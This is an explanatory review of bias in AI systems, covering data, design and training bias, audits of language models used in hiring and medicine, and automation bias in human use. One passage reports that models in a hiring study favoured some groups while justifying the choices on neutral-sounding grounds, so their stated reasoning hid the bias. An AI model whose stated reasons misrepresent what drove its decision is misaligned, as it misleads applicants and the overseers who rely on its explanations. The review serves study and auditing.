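# Sources of bias in AI systems: data, design and training, and human reliance in use

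## What bias means and how an AI system reaches a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that turn information into predictions, recommendations, classifications, text or decisions. Many of them advise a person who then decides. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) gives bail hearings, medical testing, lending and hiring as examples. "Advice" here means any output that a person takes into account, such as a score, a ranking, a label or a paragraph of text.

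A decision made this way is biased, roughly speaking, when it leans in a direction it should not. Development bias enters a system through its data, design, training or evaluation, before anyone uses it. Use bias enters later, through how people perceive, interpret or rely on the output. Many cases involve both. Statisticians, ethicists and psychologists use the word "bias" differently, so it helps to clarify its meaning before sorting these cases.

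### Three senses of the word

In statistics, bias is error that does not cancel out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts it with random error, which can distort any single result but balances out on average. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), by the philosopher Catherine Stinson, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet is pinned near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up more often, so the average height in the sample is too high, and repeating the survey with the same board repeats the error. If m is a measurement and t the true value, the bias is E[m] − t, where E[m] is the average of m over many repetitions. Bias in this sense need not harm anyone, and even a thermometer can be biased.

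Bias in the moral sense concerns how people fare. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. On their account, discrimination is unfair when the system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A program that advises a bank against lending to people who never pay their bills discriminates on reasonable grounds, whereas one that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames does not. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted such biases by origin into preexisting, technical and emergent.

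The definition needs "systematically" as well as "unfairly", as one test case shows. A random glitch alters one copy of the credit record of a person who happens to have an ethnic surname, and the program lowers their rating as a result. The applicant has suffered an injustice, but the glitch could have hit anybody, and if it happened again it would be no more likely to hit the same person or group than any other. Friedman and Nissenbaum conclude that the system is prone to error but not biased.

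Their other case is a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991. The Scud struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the system's clock. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted that count into the form it needed to predict the missile's next position. The resulting timing error grew with running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.3433 seconds after a hundred, roughly how long the battery had been on. By then the radar was searching about 687 metres away from the right place.

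The Patriot's clock was heavily biased in the statistical sense, but Friedman and Nissenbaum leave it outside their definition because the error involved no unfairness. Soldiers behind a long-running battery had worse protection than soldiers behind a recently restarted one, but not because of who they were. A definition that included this case would also include every software bug that hurts someone.

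A rule can produce unfair results even when nobody intends harm or makes a mistake. Stinson recounts that Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order for the 2020/21 school year. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the children whose surnames began with Z were overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian. Stinson also once supervised an exam in a hall where alphabetical sorting had placed about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian. Those students lost nothing, because their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. The sorting disadvantaged the Toronto pupils because it determined who got something scarce, in this case teachers.

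Psychologists use "bias" for a systematic departure from a norm of good judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced many such errors to mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. A recruiter who remembers one disastrous hire from a certain firm may overestimate the chance of another. Automation bias is also a cognitive bias. It is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount contrary information or fail to look for it. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) contrasts Kahneman and Tversky's view of mental shortcuts with that of Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that quick rules of thumb often do as well as slow deliberation.

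### Biased by what standard?

Philosophers have looked for something that all these uses share. Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) proposes that bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who misapplies a rule in the same way to both teams is incompetent, but few people would call him biased. Johnson defends a rival account, in which a bias is whatever leads a person or program from incomplete evidence to a definite conclusion. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which is why shading on a flat page can look like a bump. Learning programs also need assumptions, which computer scientists call inductive biases, to predict anything about cases outside their data. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* replies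 that many typical cases of bias do not fit this account of reasoning from incomplete evidence.

The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because Johnson accepts that a neutral notion of bias needs a further account of what makes some biases bad. That account again requires some standard.

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) treats bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match Pittsburgh's driving habits perfectly and still be biased as a car for the whole United States. In the figures the paper cites, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages deviate from women's share of the population, but they aren't enough to determine whether there is a moral wrong. That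 depends on how people came to be in those jobs and on what a fair distribution would look like.

Some deviations are harmless, and people introduce others on purpose. Statisticians routinely accept some bias in an estimate to reduce its variance, or scatter around its own average. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance, so an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9, while one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 5. With little data, the biased estimate can be more accurate. Danks and London imagine developers who accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, by training a program for allocating health care on data that reflect a fairer distribution than the one that exists.

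Legal and statistical standards for bias sometimes conflict. If the law forbids using a characteristic that carries statistical information, a program must ignore that information to meet the legal standard, and so departs from the statistical one. A claim that a system is biased is therefore incomplete unless it names the standard being used.

Critics also say the word "bias" is too abstract and makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical side effect, according to Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Specifying the group, the outcome and the size of the difference helps with both problems. A disparity is the difference between two groups in the rate of a decision or of an error. If a recruiter invites 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women to interview, the disparity is ten percentage points, but deciding whether it is unfair takes further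 argument.

### From applicant to interview

Hiring is a useful example because AI tools are already in ordinary use there. The UK's data protection regulator audited several developers and providers of these tools, whose products find potential candidates, summarise CVs and score applicants (ICO, 2024). A company might receive 400 applications for a customer-service job and have time for 20 interviews. It could buy a tool that scores every applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter would look at the scores and choose whom to invite.

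Long before that, somebody decided that the problem called for AI, and somebody chose what the tool should predict. The company wants good employees, but no database directly records who is one, so the developers need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want to know. It could be a supervisor's rating after one year, whether the person stayed for two years, or whether a past recruiter invited them. Each choice yields a different tool, and one that perfectly predicted past invitations would reproduce the habits of past recruiters.

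*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual steps in building a model, using a loan-approval system as its example, and hiring works the same way. The developers next collect records of past applicants. Each record holds features, such as qualifications and previous jobs, and a label, which is the value of the proxy for that person. If the label is a supervisor's rating, only people the company hired have one. The developers fill in missing entries and group thousands of job titles into broader categories. Then they divide the records. Of 1,000, they might use 600 to train the model, 100 to compare versions of it and 300 for a final test.

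Training produces the model, a mathematical function that takes an applicant's features and returns a number. Its predictions are poor at first, so the training procedure adjusts the model's internal values to reduce the average gap between predictions and labels, commonly measured as (prediction − label)². A well-trained model is therefore good at predicting the label, even if the label itself is flawed.

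Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical cases to show why the source of a bias matters. In the first, a researcher's model misses heart attacks in women because its data include too few women. She adds more women's records, and the model improves. In the second, her colleague's model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, seldom picks women. He also adds more women's records, but the model doesn't improve because the problem is in the ratings.

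Testing the model on the 300 held-back records shows how well it performs on people whose records were not used in training. The developers must still decide which errors matter. Applicants care most about a low score for someone who would have done well, while the employer may worry more about a high score for someone who would not have. The test can also miss bias in the labels, because it compares predictions with the same kind of label that the developers used for training. If supervisors underrated some group, a model that underrates the group equally will pass.

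Finally, the developers decide how to present the scores. They may show the raw numbers or group them into bands, such as green for 70 and above and amber for anything lower, which makes candidates who scored 69 and 70 look more different than their scores are. They also decide whether the list starts with the highest score and whether any explanation appears beside it. The recruiter then makes the choice. Besides what is on the screen, she has the cover letter, perhaps a note from a phone call, and her own beliefs about who does well in the job.

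### The decision in symbols

A short formula keeps these pieces apart:

d = h(f(x), z)

Here x is the information about an applicant that goes into the model, f is the model, and f(x) is its output, which is a score in this example but could also be a written summary. The variable z is everything else the recruiter considers. The function h is how she combines f(x) and z, and d is the decision.

Gillis and colleagues give h an exact form. In their model a person starts with a belief about the quantity in question, sees the machine's prediction, and revises the belief by the rules of probability. They measure disparity on the final decision, as the difference between what two people get who differ only in group membership. When beliefs and errors both follow bell curves, the revision comes down to a weighted average:

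revised estimate = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × z, with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

In this simple case, z is the recruiter's own prior estimate, τ is how unsure she is of it, and s is the typical size of the score's random error. If τ and s are both 10 points, the score deserves a weight of 0.5, but if s rises to 20, it deserves only 0.2. The formula defines "more weight than it deserves", but it assumes that the score's errors are random. A recruiter who does not know that the score is systematically too low for some group will not correct for it.

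Two equally able applicants, A and B, come from different groups. The recruiter's own estimate is 64 for each, the score should get a weight of 0.5, and she invites anyone who reaches 60.

| Situation | Score of A / B | Weight on score | Result for A / B | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, sound use | 70 / 70 | 0.5 | 67 / 67 | both |
| Model underrates B | 70 / 58 | 0.5 | 67 / 61 | both |
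| Model underrates B, recruiter leans on it too heavily | 70 / 58 | 0.9 | 69.4 / 58.6 | A only |
| Sound model, recruiter takes 8 points off B | 70 / 70 | 0.5 | 67 / 59 | A only |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that whether a flaw in the model affects the decision depends on the person using it, and that a sound model can still lead to an unfair result. In the third row, B lost the interview only because the model made an error and the recruiter also trusted it too much.

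Roughly, development bias lies in f and use bias lies in h, but some cases are hard to classify. If the labels record what earlier recruiters thought, f already contains their judgement. Or suppose the screen shows "80", which the developers meant as a rank (better than 80% of applicants) but the recruiter reads as an 80% chance of success. Danks and London call this interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information a program produces and the information its user needs. The model has computed its number correctly and the recruiter has read it in a natural way, so it is not obvious whether the fault lies in f or h.

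## Bias that enters through data, design and training

Long before a recruiter reads a score, the developers have made a series of choices that determine what the score will be. Suresh and Guttag find six sources of bias in that series: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning and evaluation bias. (Their seventh, deployment bias, arises once people use the system.)

They describe the process as a series of functions. People have true characteristics X and true outcomes Y, such as how good an employee someone would be. A sampling function s selects the people whose records the developers will use. Two measuring functions, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded features X′ and labels Y′. Training then produces the model f, and an evaluation function k measures its performance on test data. A fix works only if it addresses the step where the problem arises.

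### Six places where bias gets in

Historical bias arises when the world that the data describe is or was unjust. Developers can then sample and measure perfectly and still build a harmful model. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. The embedding of "nurse" is close to those of words for women, and that of "engineer" to those of words for men. A chatbot or translation program built on these embeddings can pass the stereotype on. More text of the same kind would only reproduce the pattern more precisely. Deliberately uneven sampling can help by making the training data no longer match the world, but somebody then has to decide what the data should match instead.

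Representation bias occurs when the data contain too few people of some kind, and the model works badly for them. It comes from how the data are sampled, or from the earlier choice of which population to sample. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, while 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even a perfectly drawn sample can have this problem. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has few examples from which to learn about pregnancy, although 5% is the correct share. The remedy is to collect more records from the underrepresented group.

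Measurement bias occurs when a proxy poorly represents the real quantity or is less accurate for some groups than for others. A university that measures student success by grades alone oversimplifies it. A factory that monitors one site more closely than another will record more errors there, even if workers at both sites are equally careful. Arrests are a poor proxy for crime because the same conduct leads to arrest more often in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Measurement bias can be corrected by choosing a better proxy or changing how people record it.

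Measurement and historical bias are easy to confuse, and researchers draw the line in different places. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, call bias in labels annotator bias when people label records specifically for training, and historical bias when the labels are real past decisions. Suresh and Guttag count human ratings as measurements whenever the ratings stand in for something else. Under their definitions, one test is whether the problem would disappear if the developers could observe the true outcome. If supervisors underrate a group that does the job equally well, the problem would disappear, so it is measurement bias. If the group does the job less well because employers never trained its members, the problem would remain, and the bias is historical.

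Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. A two-year gap on a CV may mean military service in one country and unemployment in another. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which phrases that would sound aggressive elsewhere were lines from a local rapper. Unlike representation bias, aggregation bias can persist when every group has plenty of records. Developers can let the relation between features and label differ by group, or transform the features so that they mean the same thing for every group. Hiding group membership from the model is unlikely to help, since the model then has even less information to tell the meanings apart.

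Learning bias comes from how training selects a model. Most training procedures minimise average error, and a small group hardly affects an average. For example, a model that errs on 10% of a majority making up 95% of the data, and on 40% of the remaining 5%, has an overall error rate of 11.5%. A second model that errs on 9% of the majority and 50% of the minority has an overall rate of 11.05%, so a procedure that minimises only average error will select it. Differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data, also reduces the influence of rare kinds of people, as does shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run. The direct fix is to change the objective or the training procedure, though more balanced data can also help.

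Evaluation bias arises in how a model is tested, including in the test data. It lets a model with distorted predictions pass and steers developers towards whatever scores well on the test, though it does not distort the predictions directly. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common tests for face-analysis software. A program that failed on a third of the Adience images of dark-skinned women and on 1% of the rest would still score above 96%. Reporting results separately for each group, or building a more representative test, exposes the failure but does not fix the model.

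Hellström and colleagues conclude that bias in the building process may or may not affect the finished model, and that the effect is sometimes good. A model may still work for an underrepresented group if that group is similar enough to everyone else. Some bias is also necessary, because all learning needs inductive bias.

### Why more data helped one model and not the other

The chain explains why adding women's records worked for the heart-attack detector but not for the résumé scorer. The detector's fault was in s, which the new records changed. Adding records to the scorer's data also changed s, but the scorer's fault was in t, and the new records came with ratings from the same kind of biased rater.

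Suppose raters give women 8 points less on average than equally suitable men, and individual ratings vary around that lower average with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that estimates the suitability of one type of female applicant by averaging n such ratings has a squared bias of 8² = 64 and a variance of 20²/n. With 25 ratings, its expected squared error is 64 + 16 = 80. With 400, it is 64 + 1 = 65, and more data cannot bring it below 64. If the heart-attack labels vary just as much but are right on average, the same increase in data cuts the expected squared error from 16 to 1.

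To help the women in his data, the colleague needs different labels, perhaps from a work test that assessors mark without knowing who took it. Adding data worked for the first researcher only because her labels were sound. If doctors had missed heart attacks in some of the women, their records would say "no heart attack", and adding more of those records would have trained the model to miss such cases too. Suresh and Guttag point out that anyone who repairs a model by collecting more data implicitly assumes that the measurements are acceptable.

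### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known example of a faulty label comes from American health care in the 2010s. Health systems used commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enrol in programmes that gave extra help. One widely used algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost to treat, as a proxy for need. Sick people usually cost more to treat, but cost understates the needs of people who get less care than others who are just as sick.

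*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

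The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients, so checking it against its own label would have found little wrong. The researchers also trained their own models to test the effect of changing the label, keeping the patients and the kind of model the same. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

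According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. The national data partly address this limitation, but only for this one product.

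The later paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which facts about a patient a model should use when its label is biased. Adding information can make such a model worse, though developers often assume it can only help. A feature does harm if, after the other features are taken into account, it predicts a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. For example, living far from a clinic might lower a patient's spending while slightly raising their need. A model trained to predict cost would then give distant patients lower scores, and would serve them better without data on distance.

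### Language models and matched résumés

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, can score an applicant without any past ratings from the employer. There may be no single label to inspect, so researchers mostly test the output. They use a method from labour economics called the correspondence experiment, in which they compare the responses to copies of one application that differ only in a cue such as the name. In one such experiment, researchers sent over 83,000 applications to human employers, who contacted applicants less often if their names were distinctively Black, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

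Early studies of language models in hiring found conflicting biases. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) had eight language models rate eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than White candidates.

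The widest comparison so far suggests that the direction of the racial gap changed as developers released new models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a Black or White name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. In most pairs, both profiles got the same answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, only the White candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points (510 of 24,024 pairs). Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 percentage points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. A similar test on gender gave a similar pattern, as results for a selection of the models show.

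| Model | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest roughly that developers first copied society's bias, then overcorrected, and finally got it right. They credit changes in the later stage of training, when developers tune a model towards the answers they want. But their experiment did not vary the training, and only one of the models they tested dates from 2023, while the newest came out in April 2026.

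Studies of GPT-3.5 disagree about whether it is biased and which groups it favours. In Gaebler's test it rated women and minority candidates higher, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two earlier résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither. Separate figures for race and gender can also hide how models treat people with a particular combination of the two. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers summarise their large randomised experiment, in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

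Studies disagree partly because they test models in different settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first ran simple tests in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models showed almost no racial or gender gap when told not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. The models justified these decisions on neutral-sounding grounds, so reading their written reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

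The direction of a model's measured gender bias depends on what the model has to decide. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to make hiring and pay decisions about the same 120 résumés. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely than otherwise identical men to get the job. Yet most of the models offered women less pay, though the gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries. An employer would therefore often reach opposite conclusions about which gender a tool favoured, depending on whether they audited only hiring or only pay.

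Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a pay gap in the same direction. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the versions differed in wording as well as name. The men's contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way.

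To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and swapped the words and the names. The male-coded words raised the salary in all eight cases. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role, by 1.19% to 1.47%, and in one of four in the expert role. For GPT-4o mini, the name, title and pronouns made no detectable difference in either role. A good part of the apparent response to gender was therefore a response to wording. This matters because real applicants and referees choose different words.

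Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked GPT-4o mini to write résumés for 54 occupations, changing only the applicant's name. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the model then graded the résumés, it scored older men highest, but young women above young men. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, while online images, videos and text consistently present women as younger. If the model learned the pattern from those sources, its bias would come from inaccurate data rather than, as is usually argued, from data that reflect an unequal world. That would make it a problem of sampling or measurement more than historical bias in Suresh and Guttag's sense.

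Results outside hiring are just as mixed. Omar and colleagues ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic variations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that the bias varied by model and task. One, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women. In recommendation letters, a gender gap seems to have narrowed. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) found gender differences in the language of ChatGPT's letters. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) compared thirty pairs of letters from ChatGPT 5 and found no significant difference in length or broad measures of language, and only small differences in particular kinds of word. However,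 the sample was small and all the letters were for surgical trainees.

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest repair, but it is unreliable. It failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic settings and had no consistent effect in Gerszberg's tests. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese-format résumés, and that fairness instructions did not remove the gap. Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. They compared the numbers a model computes when it reads about Black and White people, or about women and men, and took the average difference as a direction. As the model read new résumés, they moved its internal state to the midpoint along that direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. Because this method treats the symptom, it is useful when nobody knows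 which part of the training caused the bias.

### What a test of the model alone can establish

If two versions of a résumé differ only in the name and the model's scores differ by more than chance, the name caused the difference. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of real applicants, because real groups may also differ in experience or qualifications. The evidence covers only the model, instruction and kind of job tested. A name can suggest class or citizenship as well as race, so the test doesn't establish which of these affected the score.

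Passing a bias test is limited evidence that a system is unbiased. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applications. It would pass any test that changes only names, but the rest of the application can still reveal which group an applicant belongs to. When they deleted these details from their real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of a college's alumni network was enough to bring back racial bias.

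Matched tests also fail to detect a bad label. The health algorithm did not use race as an input, so it would have given the same score to two records that differed only in whether the patient was Black or White. It would have passed the test while directing help away from sicker Black patients. Finding that fault required a measure of health that was independent of the label. A résumé scorer that gives everyone 70 would also treat all names alike, but it would be useless, so an audit also needs to check how well the system does its task.

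Who gets selected depends not only on the average gap in scores but also on the cut-off, which the employer sets outside the model. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original Texas applications from 1 to 5 and tried different cut-offs. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, there was almost no difference. These estimates are imprecise.

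The gap in invitations also depends on how the recruiter uses the model's recommendations. If she follows GPT-3.5 in a random half of cases and otherwise invites Black and White candidates at equal rates, the 2.12-point gap shrinks to 1.06 points. If she accepts a "no" more readily for Black candidates than for White ones, the gap can grow well beyond 2.12 points, even though the model's outputs are the same.

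## Bias in how people perceive and rely on AI

A recruiter who relies too heavily on a model's scores can deny a candidate an interview because of a small flaw in the model, while ignoring good scores wastes most of the benefit of a sound one. Most of the research is about relying too heavily, which is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI in hiring, quotes the classic definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept the machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through themselves.

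Relying too much on AI leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If a hiring tool checks for expired licences and overlooks one, a recruiter who has stopped reading the licence section will overlook it too. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, because the user has no advice to question.

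### Origins in aviation

The idea of automation bias comes largely from research on pilots. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested misuse in *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000), they gave 80 student volunteers a basic flight simulator, and half of them also got an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

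Adding a second pilot does not prevent overreliance on an automated aid. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow its directives when other information contradicted them.

### What automation bias is not

Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that in medicine, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable and they are at the end of a shift. A complacent doctor doesn't look at contrary evidence, whereas one with automation bias may look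 at it and still discount it. The two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey explain both through attention.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first information they receive, even if it is irrelevant. A colleague's guess can anchor a judgment as easily as a machine's output.

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour what they already believe. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and accepts an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia without checking may be showing confirmation bias, whereas one who drops a well-founded suspicion because the AI disagrees is showing automation bias. The two biases can combine, for instance when people more readily follow AI advice that fits their beliefs about a social group.

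Over-reliance on AI is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. People sometimes rely on a system they distrust, perhaps to save time, and sometimes check one they trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. What people said accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

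Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject correct advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms, which can arise after people see an algorithm make a mistake. People also often give too little weight to advice from other people. They typically move their estimate about 30% of the way towards an adviser's, when moving about halfway would often be more accurate.

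Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a single cause, too much trust in the machine, when several mechanisms can produce the same error.

### When following wrong advice is a mistake

To identify automation bias, researchers need some estimate of how much weight the system's advice deserved, which is harder to determine than it seems.

Suppose that advice on yes-or-no decisions is right in 90 of 100 cases, and that a person deciding alone would be right in 75. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, her best policy is to follow all of it, which gives her 90 right answers. If she followed it in a random 80% of cases and relied on herself in the rest, she would expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87. Somebody who looked only at the ten cases with wrong advice would see her accept it every time and might diagnose a severe bias, even though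 she followed the best policy available to her.

Now suppose she could spot four of the ten errors without raising any false alarms, and nobody with her information could spot the other six. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so she could get 94 right. If she still follows every AI answer, she gets 90 right and loses four points through over-reliance.

If she caught the four errors but also raised five false alarms by rejecting good advice, she would end up with 89, slightly worse than if she had followed blindly. Checking also takes time, so finding four errors in a hundred may be well worth it for cancer diagnoses but not for film recommendations.

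Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this reasoning exact. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the advice when it differs from her own answer:

γ = Pr(final decision = advice | advice ≠ own answer)

The analysis leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree, because those cases don't show whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. It then compares the person's score with two others. The rational baseline, here 90, is the score from always using the better of the two sources. The rational benchmark, here 94, is the best expected score for someone who has the same information and uses it perfectly. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the benchmark is also 90.

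Suppose that, in the same example, her own first answer is right in 4 of the 10 cases where the advice is wrong and in 71 of the 90 where the advice is right. Alone, she would get 75 right, and she would disagree with the advice in 23 cases. She is right in 4 of those and the advice is right in 19, so her ideal reliance level is 19/23, or about 83%. If she always follows the advice, her level is 100%, and the four points she loses come from relying too much.

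Another person might follow the advice in 19 of the 23 disagreements, the ideal number, but give up all 4 of her right answers and reject 4 good corrections. She would score 86, losing eight points because she can't tell when the advice is better than her own judgement. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss (in the sense of telling things apart), as opposed to reliance loss. Learning how accurate the system is overall might help someone who generally relies on it too much or too little, but would do little for her.

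### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Most experiments use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on which measures to use. The measures below all describe the same person, who always follows the advice in the example above.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 10/10, or 100% |
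| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 19/19, or 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 0/4, or 0% |
| Loss against the rational benchmark | Best attainable accuracy − actual accuracy | 4 points if she could spot four errors, 0 if she could not |

The over-reliance rate compares her with someone who knows every right answer. It also counts the six cases in which she and the advice made the same mistake, even though the advice may not have influenced her. The two relative measures avoid that problem by requiring an answer from her before she sees the advice and counting only the cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this approach and sorts the outcomes into correct self-reliance, incorrect self-reliance, correct reliance on the AI,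 and over-reliance. But these measures still count it as an error when she gives up a right answer that was only a guess. Only the last measure takes into account what she could have done with the information she had.

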